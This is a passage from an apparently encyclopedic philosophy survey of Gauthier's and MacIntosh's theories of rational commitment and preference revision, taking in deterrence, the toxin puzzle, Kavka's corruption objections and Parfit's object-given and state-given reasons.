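Gauthier had once defended nuclear retaliation on the same grounds as cooperation, that it expressed an intention worth having. By 1994 he thought that only some useful commitments are rational to keep. Gauthier contrasts two cases involving neighbouring farmers. In one, a farmer who is about to sell up and retire to Florida assures his neighbour that he will help with her harvest if she first helps with his. He will gain nothing by keeping his word, but if he keeps it he will still be better off than if he had harvested alone. In the other, he threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if she stops doing her part. If she stops anyway and he carries out the threat, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than if he had never threatened her and had maintained it alone.

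Under Gauthier's 1994 rule, an agent should keep a commitment only if they expect that keeping it will leave them better off than never having made it. The table shows how this rule applies to the four main cases.

| Case | Had she never committed herself | If she keeps the commitment | Keep it, on the 1994 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, when her partner has cooperated | 2 | 3 | Yes |
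| Newcomb's problem, Gauthier's version | Probably $1,000 | Probably $1,000,000 | Yes |
| Toxin puzzle | No money and no illness | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | Yes |
| Deterrence, after an attack | 50 units of harm | 100 units of harm | No |

MacIntosh's agent would keep all four commitments, acting on preferences she had revised. Gauthier treats the last case differently because the leader learns from the threat's failure that making it did her no good, however sensible it was at the time. If she carries it out, she ignores what she has learned. By contrast, a farmer whose neighbour has helped him learns only that his assurance worked.

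Gauthier illustrates a drawback of the rule with a risky assurance. Suppose exchanging help is worth 8 to the farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while harvesting alone is worth 5. He can expect 6.4 from assuring his neighbour that he will return her help whatever happens. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have got alone, so on the 1994 rule he would not keep it. He can therefore sincerely promise help only if things turn out well. His neighbour can then expect 8 if she helps him, but she gets 9 if she doesn't, so she stays at home and he gets 5 from harvesting alone.

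Gauthier partly repairs this by letting people adopt policies. A firm may do well overall from a policy of retaliating against competitors who cut prices, and it can then be rational to retaliate even when doing so loses money. But he excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, of which nuclear retaliation is the plainest example. Carrying out such a threat would bring a greater loss than the whole policy could ever gain.

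### MacIntosh's charge of conflicting advice

In 2013 MacIntosh admitted that intuition does not settle the matter. Someone who keeps an assurance also gives up an advantage when she acts, because she could do better by breaking it. Unlike a leader who carries out a threat, she has the consolation of being better off than if she had never made the commitment. But a leader who refuses to make threats also gives up an excellent chance of preventing an attack. MacIntosh suggests that Gauthier's new agent chooses commitments to avoid the worst possible disaster, whereas his earlier agent chose them to maximize expected utility.

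He therefore looks for a contradiction in the 1994 theory. Even if the leader cannot simply decide to intend retaliation, she could acquire the intention another way, such as by having someone brainwash her into wanting revenge. Her life would go worse if she didn't, so by Gauthier's standard she ought to do it. But it would leave her with an intention that Gauthier considers irrational, so she also ought not to do it. MacIntosh thinks any theory has this problem if it requires people to do what advances their desires but forbids them to form useful intentions to act against those desires. This includes the standard theory, unless it allows preferences to change.

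The argument depends on the premise that if an intention is irrational, so is any action that would produce it. Parfit's example of a man who took a drug to defeat a robber gives a reason to doubt this, since taking the drug was rational even though it made him insane. In his 1994 article, Gauthier himself found no formal inconsistency in the view that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. MacIntosh accepts something similar for machines, saying that the leader could rationally put on a device that would force her finger onto the button, even though pressing it freely would be irrational.

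Another difficulty with the brainwashing example is that it does not show that Gauthier gives conflicting advice. Once the leader wants revenge, retaliating may well leave her better off by her new desires than if she had never committed herself to it. Her intention would then pass Gauthier's test, and there would be nothing wrong with having arranged it. The example does support MacIntosh's own proposal, though, because it suggests that by Gauthier's standard she should change her desires if someone offers her a safe way to do it, and that she can then retaliate rationally.

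MacIntosh claims that his theory never requires anyone to do what she then regards as making her life worse. That is true, but only because her preferences have changed. A leader who retaliates still brings about the worst outcome by her original preferences, which is what Gauthier had revised his theory to avoid.

Both of these theories of Gauthier's allowed particular actions that do not maximize. In "Twenty-Five On" (2013) and other late essays, he went further and rejected maximization as the core of rational deliberation. According to *Rational Deliberation*, Hurley's review of Gauthier's selected writings, he came to think that people dealing with one another should aim at an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, so prisoners should cooperate. Hurley mentions no reply to MacIntosh. But MacIntosh judges a theory by how well following it serves the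 agent's own desires, while Gauthier's late theory is based on mutual benefit. Prisoners who accepted the new theory could cooperate without revising their preferences. Retaliation would be harder to justify this way, because after an attack both sides do better if the leader holds back.

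## Is the benefit of having a preference a reason to have it?

In all of these cases, MacIntosh's agent comes to want something because wanting it benefits her. In 1992 MacIntosh listed three reasons that philosophers usually accept for preferring a thing. It may be objectively good. It may have a property the agent already likes in other things, as when someone who enjoys Fellini's films learns that a film is one of his. Or it may help to bring about something she already wants, as good grades help her get into graduate school. MacIntosh adds a fourth reason, which is that *preferring* the thing would help bring about what she already wants. For example, a leader who hates harm can find nothing to like in retaliation, and retaliating would not prevent any harm, but preferring to retaliate would.

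### Adopted as a means, held as an end

MacIntosh argues that the leader, who came to prefer retaliating in order to prevent an attack, has no reason by her new ranking to return to her old one if the attack comes anyway. One might object that the preference has then failed and she should drop it, as people stop wanting a ladder once they have picked the apples. MacIntosh replies that this confuses why she acquired the preference with what it is a preference for. She acquired it as a means, but she now wants retaliation for its own sake, so the preference is basic and does not lapse when it stops being useful. The same holds for the prisoner who has come to want to cooperate.

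People sometimes come to love things they took up for another purpose. A boy may learn the piano to please his mother and go on playing after she dies because he has come to love music. But he came to love it by playing, not by noticing that loving it would be useful. MacIntosh needs it to be possible and rational to acquire a preference in this second way too.

### Kavka's three corruptions

Kavka had considered whether the leader could simply come to prefer retaliating, and he rejected the idea. As MacIntosh reports his view, retaliation is not preferable by her present standards, so she cannot rationally start preferring it just because that would help. She has to treat herself as a mechanism and arrange to have it rewired. Arranging this may be rational, but undergoing it is not, and it corrupts her in one of three ways:

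- She acquires a tendency to retaliate against her own preferences.
- She acquires a preference for retaliating and a tendency to act on it, although her preferences on balance still oppose it.
- Her preferences or beliefs change so thoroughly that she favours retaliating on balance. She is then rational by her new attitudes but not by her old ones.

MacIntosh agrees with Kavka about the first two, since in both she acts against what she prefers on balance. He also agrees about the third if she has changed her beliefs for convenience, for instance by persuading herself that retaliation does no harm, but not if she has changed only her preferences. Kavka needs a standard she fails to meet in order to call her corrupt, and the only one he offers is her earlier preferences, which gave her reason to make the change.

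Kavka could answer that her old preferences gave her reason to acquire the new one but not to approve of what it leads to. A client may have good reason to hire a ruthless lawyer and still deplore what the lawyer does. MacIntosh can accept this, because he claims that the old preferences have no authority over someone who had good reason to give them up, not that retaliation looks good by those preferences. Whether she is corrupt depends on whether he is right about that.

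Kavka also objected on moral grounds that a good person, besides hating harm, refuses to intend wrongful acts, acts as a good person would, and never makes herself less virtuous. MacIntosh answers that a leader who cares most about her own virtue is not in the dilemma, since changing her preferences would go against what she most wants. If she gives equal priority to preventing harm and guarding her virtue, her preferences conflict and she needs to rank them. This reply is fair, but it means that some leaders should let the attack come rather than become people who would retaliate.

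### Where justification stops

In his referee's report on the 1992 paper, Kavka also objected that if a preference is justified only by serving an earlier one, and that one only by serving another, nothing justifies the first. He asked why anyone should care whether such preferences are satisfied, unless they are "anchored in the features of the targeted states of affairs".

MacIntosh answers that a preference can be reasonable without a reason for it, as long as there is no reason against it. One person may be born liking chocolate and another liking anything but chocolate. Both preferences are reasonable, because each leads its owner to get what she likes. No one needs a further reason to care whether a basic preference is satisfied, because wanting something for its own sake already involves caring about it. He adds that appealing to objective value would not help, because a person can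 believe that something is good without caring about it.

This addresses why satisfaction matters, but it leaves almost no grounds for criticizing people's first preferences. For example, someone born with a taste for cruelty passes the test as easily as the chocolate lover does.

MacIntosh (1998), in *Categorically Rational Preferences and the Structure of Morality*, tries to be more selective about which preferences can be reasons for action. He argues that preferences qualify only if they do not aim at the impossible, the agent can act on them in her circumstances, what they aim at is attainable, and having them makes attaining it more likely. A group's preferences must meet these conditions jointly. He claims that people who started with such preferences would not be malevolent, bullying, stingy or self-enslaving, because preferences of those kinds would involve a circularity or contradiction.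 At worst they would face prisoner's dilemmas, where they would rationally come to prefer mutual cooperation. They would never acquire immoral preferences, so morality would reduce to rationality.

Malevolence can lead to contradiction. Suppose Ann wants only that Ben not get what he wants, and Ben wants only that Ann get what she wants. If Ann gets what she wants, Ben does too, so she doesn't. If she doesn't, neither does Ben, so she does. But most malice has a more definite object. A sadist who wants his neighbour to be in pain wants something possible, and his wanting it makes it more likely. Only the joint condition could rule out his preference, since the neighbour wants to be free of pain and they can't both get what they want. It is unclear why someone who reasons only from ends to means should consider his own preference irrational because it conflicts with another person's.

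Three years later, in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) wrote that a person with no preferences may rationally acquire any preferences. They need to be well ordered, but only so that they can always guide her choices. This view is closer to the chocolate example, and it again allows the sadist's preferences.

### Wanting something, or wanting to want it

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel mentioned preference revision sceptically in 1988, and MacIntosh credits him with asking whether the benefit of preferring retaliation justifies preferring it, or only preferring *to have that preference*. If it justifies only the second, the leader may want to prefer retaliation and still not prefer it, just as someone may want to enjoy opera and still find it dull.

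MacIntosh replies that in paradoxical choice situations, showing that it is preferable to prefer something also shows that the thing itself is preferable. He compares this with belief, where an argument that a belief is true is also an argument for what is believed. He recognizes that the comparison is imperfect, since a belief is true exactly when things are as it represents them, but it may be useful to prefer something dreadful. His claim that paradoxical situations are an exception mostly restates what Sobel questioned.

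A comparison with belief also provides an argument against MacIntosh. If someone offers a woman a million dollars to believe that Paris is in Spain, the money is not evidence that it is, and she would be irrational to believe it for the money. MacIntosh accepts this but says that preferences are different, because beliefs have to follow the evidence and basic preferences have no comparable standard. A follower of Hume should find this convincing. Anyone who thinks that preferences should follow what is worth wanting will say that the leader is in the same position as the woman. MacIntosh suggests that even on this view, the value of preferring retaliation might count as evidence that retaliating is better, all things considered. That is hard to accept, because the whole benefit comes from having the preference, and would still come from it however terrible retaliation was.

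Parfit later introduced terms for the two kinds of reason in this dispute. *Object-given* reasons for a desire come from features of what is desired, and *state-given* reasons come from the effects of desiring it. He thinks supposed state-given reasons are really reasons to want to have the desire and to try to bring it about. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discuss a demon who threatens to punish people unless they admire him. The threat gives people an excellent motive for admiring him but does not make him admirable. Christian Piller disagrees with Parfit and defends the view that the benefits of an attitude can be genuine reasons for it. This debate is about reasons and value in general, and its challenge to MacIntosh does not depend on anything about the prisoner's dilemma.

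If Parfit is right, much of MacIntosh's advice still holds. The leader has reason to make herself prefer retaliating, and once she does, retaliating maximizes her expected utility given her new preferences. But on MacIntosh's criterion, a choice is rational only if the preferences behind it are rational too, and hers would not be. She would be like the people in Parfit's cases against Gauthier, who have good reason to acquire a disposition but no good reason to act on it. The woman in the toxin puzzle would be worse off than the leader, because Kavka's rules forbid her from using any indirect means to change herself.

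In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff raises a similar difficulty for theories that explain intentions in terms of desires. On Robert Audi's theory, as Mintoff describes it, anyone who adopts an intention to mow a neighbour's lawn comes to want to do that more than anything else, and so has a very good reason to do it. Mintoff objects that such theories upset the usual relation between preferring something and judging it preferable. MacIntosh upsets that relation deliberately, so he must also answer the objection.

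### Changing preferences at will

MacIntosh thinks that a rational person's preferences would change directly once she saw the advantage of changing them, just as she believes it is raining when she sees the rain. He does not think of preference revision as something a person does, like raising an arm. His everyday example is an adolescent boy who longs for acceptance and learns that others will accept him only if he stops needing their approval.

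A leader whose preferences do not change directly can still arrange to be conditioned. In the earlier deterrence example, this would be worthwhile as long as the conditioning did less than 44 units of harm. Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, is doubtful about such arrangements. He imagines Ulysses distorting his own future judgment so that he will choose to sail home past the Sirens, and says this is not easy to recognize as rational commitment.

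In 2013 MacIntosh imagined people whose desires change automatically whenever this would help bring about what they desire. They always do what serves their desires and never intend to do otherwise. He sees nothing irrational about them, supposes that they might pity the rest of us, and concludes that a fully rational person would be like them. In his view, people think such a change would take a pill or a hypnotist only because they doubt that reason requires it.

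The example suggests that such people break no rule of means-end reasoning, but it does not show that people whose desires stay the same break one. Inferring that rational people can change their desires because they would do better if they could is the kind of argument MacIntosh criticized in Gauthier. The ability could also be dangerous, because someone who could read these people's desires might use a series of rewards to replace every desire they started with. MacIntosh says that they would be irrational to make themselves unable to change, because this would not maximize. But it would maximize if they expected to meet more manipulators than useful bargains.

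David Schmidtz suggests that new ends can be useful even when nobody else responds to them. A man who cares only about staying alive gets bored and careless, so he forms a desire to raise children, and this makes him look after himself. MacIntosh replies that the new desire helps only because it makes up for his irrational carelessness about what he wants most. So for fully rational people, the fourth reason matters only when their preferences affect others. MacIntosh allows that Schmidtz's account fits people as they are.

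MacIntosh said in 2013 that he hoped to deal with Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) one day, but he has not yet answered Millgram. In the 1998 collection *Preferences*, Millgram also debated with Sydney Shoemaker about deciding what to desire. Many of the objections MacIntosh answers came to him through referees, commentators and colleagues.

### Getting what one no longer wants

In 1993 MacIntosh gave a harsher version of the marbles story. The owner will give the woman five marbles only if she comes to hate them. If she does, he will force five on her even though she will want none. MacIntosh says that she should still change, because when she decides, she prefers five marbles to none. Her hatred will not be irrational once she has it, since giving it up would not get rid of the marbles.

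One objection is that a preference has to exist to be satisfied, so someone who loves marbles cannot satisfy that love by losing it. MacIntosh answers with the example of life insurance, which people buy so that their families will be provided for after they die. If people could rationally want only what they would still want when it came about, they would have to want to be both dead and alive, and buying life insurance would make no sense.

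MacIntosh therefore separates satisfaction from utility. A preference is satisfied when what was preferred comes about, even if nobody still has the preference. A person gets utility only if she still has the preference when that happens. If an adult inherits baseball cards that he wanted only as a child, his childhood preference is satisfied, but he gains no utility. MacIntosh takes the instruction to maximize *expected* utility to mean that one should make what one now prefers more likely, whether or not one will be there to enjoy it.

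The insurance example shows that some preferences can be satisfied after they are gone. But people want some things only if they will still want them when they get them. Someone who plans to have curry tonight does not want it if she will have lost her taste for it by then. MacIntosh allows for preferences of this kind. So a woman who wants marbles in order to enjoy them should turn down the owner's offer, and only someone who wants to own them regardless of how she will feel about them should accept it. The objection is weaker against his account of deterrence, because a leader who hates harm wants people to live whether or not she continues to care about them.

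Another objection is that the woman should take her future hatred of marbles into account. MacIntosh replies that nobody can choose by present and future preferences together when they conflict. If he wants to spend his money on films now but will wish at fifty that he had bought a house, choosing by both preferences would require him to prefer films to the house and the house to films. This doesn't follow, since a parent can weigh the conflicting wishes of two children without contradicting herself. His better reply is that means-end reasoning alone gives people no reason to serve their future wishes unless they care about those wishes now.

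### Christ and Dr Strangelove

Perhaps someone with very different preferences would not be the same person. MacIntosh imagines Christ, who loves everyone, facing an evil empire that will attack his people unless he would retaliate. To prevent the attack, he has to acquire the values of Dr Strangelove, who loves violence when provoked. We would naturally say that the person with those values is no longer Christ.

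MacIntosh thinks that whether someone remains the same person after a change of values depends on how the change comes about. If someone wiped Christ's brain against his will and gave it Strangelove's psychology, Christ would be gone. But if Christ changed because he saw that his love of people required it, his later values would have developed rationally from his earlier ones. MacIntosh compares this to a person who changes her mind when she gets new evidence and is still herself, even if her new belief is the opposite of her old one. On his view, persons are psychologies that update themselves rationally, so their identity over time depends on how their stages are connected, not on how similar the stages are.

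This reply assumes that changing one's values because the change is beneficial is as rational as changing one's beliefs on evidence, which Kavka and Sobel doubted. The case where Christ chooses to take a pill is also less clear. He has a good reason to take it, but the pill would work much as the brain-wiping does. The answer may not matter much for deterrence, because a love of people can be satisfied by their survival even if the person who loved them no longer exists. A woman's desire to own marbles, by contrast, cannot be satisfied once she no longer exists.

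### The charge of bad faith

Someone who knows how terrible retaliation is, and comes to want it because wanting it is useful, may seem to be betraying what she knows. In 2013 MacIntosh tried to show that this charge of bad faith rests on a contradiction. Suppose that there is some aim a rational person must always have, such as minimizing harm. Then:

1. She must do whatever best promotes the aim.
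2. She must never intend, even conditionally, to act against it.
3. In some possible situation, the act that best promotes it would leave her with such an intention.

The first rule requires her to do that act, and MacIntosh argues that the second forbids it. He concludes that no aim is permanently required, so there is no permanent standard by which changing one's aims could be bad faith. He applies the argument to any proposed aim, including obedience to universal moral laws. Adding exceptions does not help, he says, because one can always imagine a demon who will make her violate the amended aim unless she forms an intention to violate it under certain unlikely conditions.

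Like his charge against Gauthier, this argument needs the doubtful premise that if an intention is irrational, so is any act that would produce it. A defender of permanent aims can reject the premise and say that the leader should do the act even though the intention it gives her will be irrational. That advice is uncomfortable, but she can follow it. MacIntosh had argued in 2001 that a theory of this kind uses two conflicting measures of whether acts are rational. But the theory can avoid this by judging the act of acquiring a desire by its results and the desire itself by what it is a desire for.

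MacIntosh also gives an account of how people come to have moral aims. He says children begin as "tiny, selfish gorillas" who cannot hide what they want from their parents. Their parents reward them with trust and approval only once they care about fairness for its own sake, so the children come to care about it because doing so benefits them. He thinks that a person who became moral for such reasons can rationally stop being moral for reasons of the same kind, and that something can be good even if she does not always have reason to pursue it.

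If moral education worked only like this, it would be good evidence that people acquire basic preferences because of the benefits. But parents also explain to children what is wrong with hurting others, which gives them a reason to care that concerns the hurt itself. A child who learned to care in this way would still have that reason in the deterrence dilemma, no matter how useful it became to stop caring.

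MacIntosh admits he has not settled the related charge that wanting to retaliate would be insane. His view implies either that a sane leader would come to want to retaliate or that a rational person is not always sane. He thinks the second may be less plausible.
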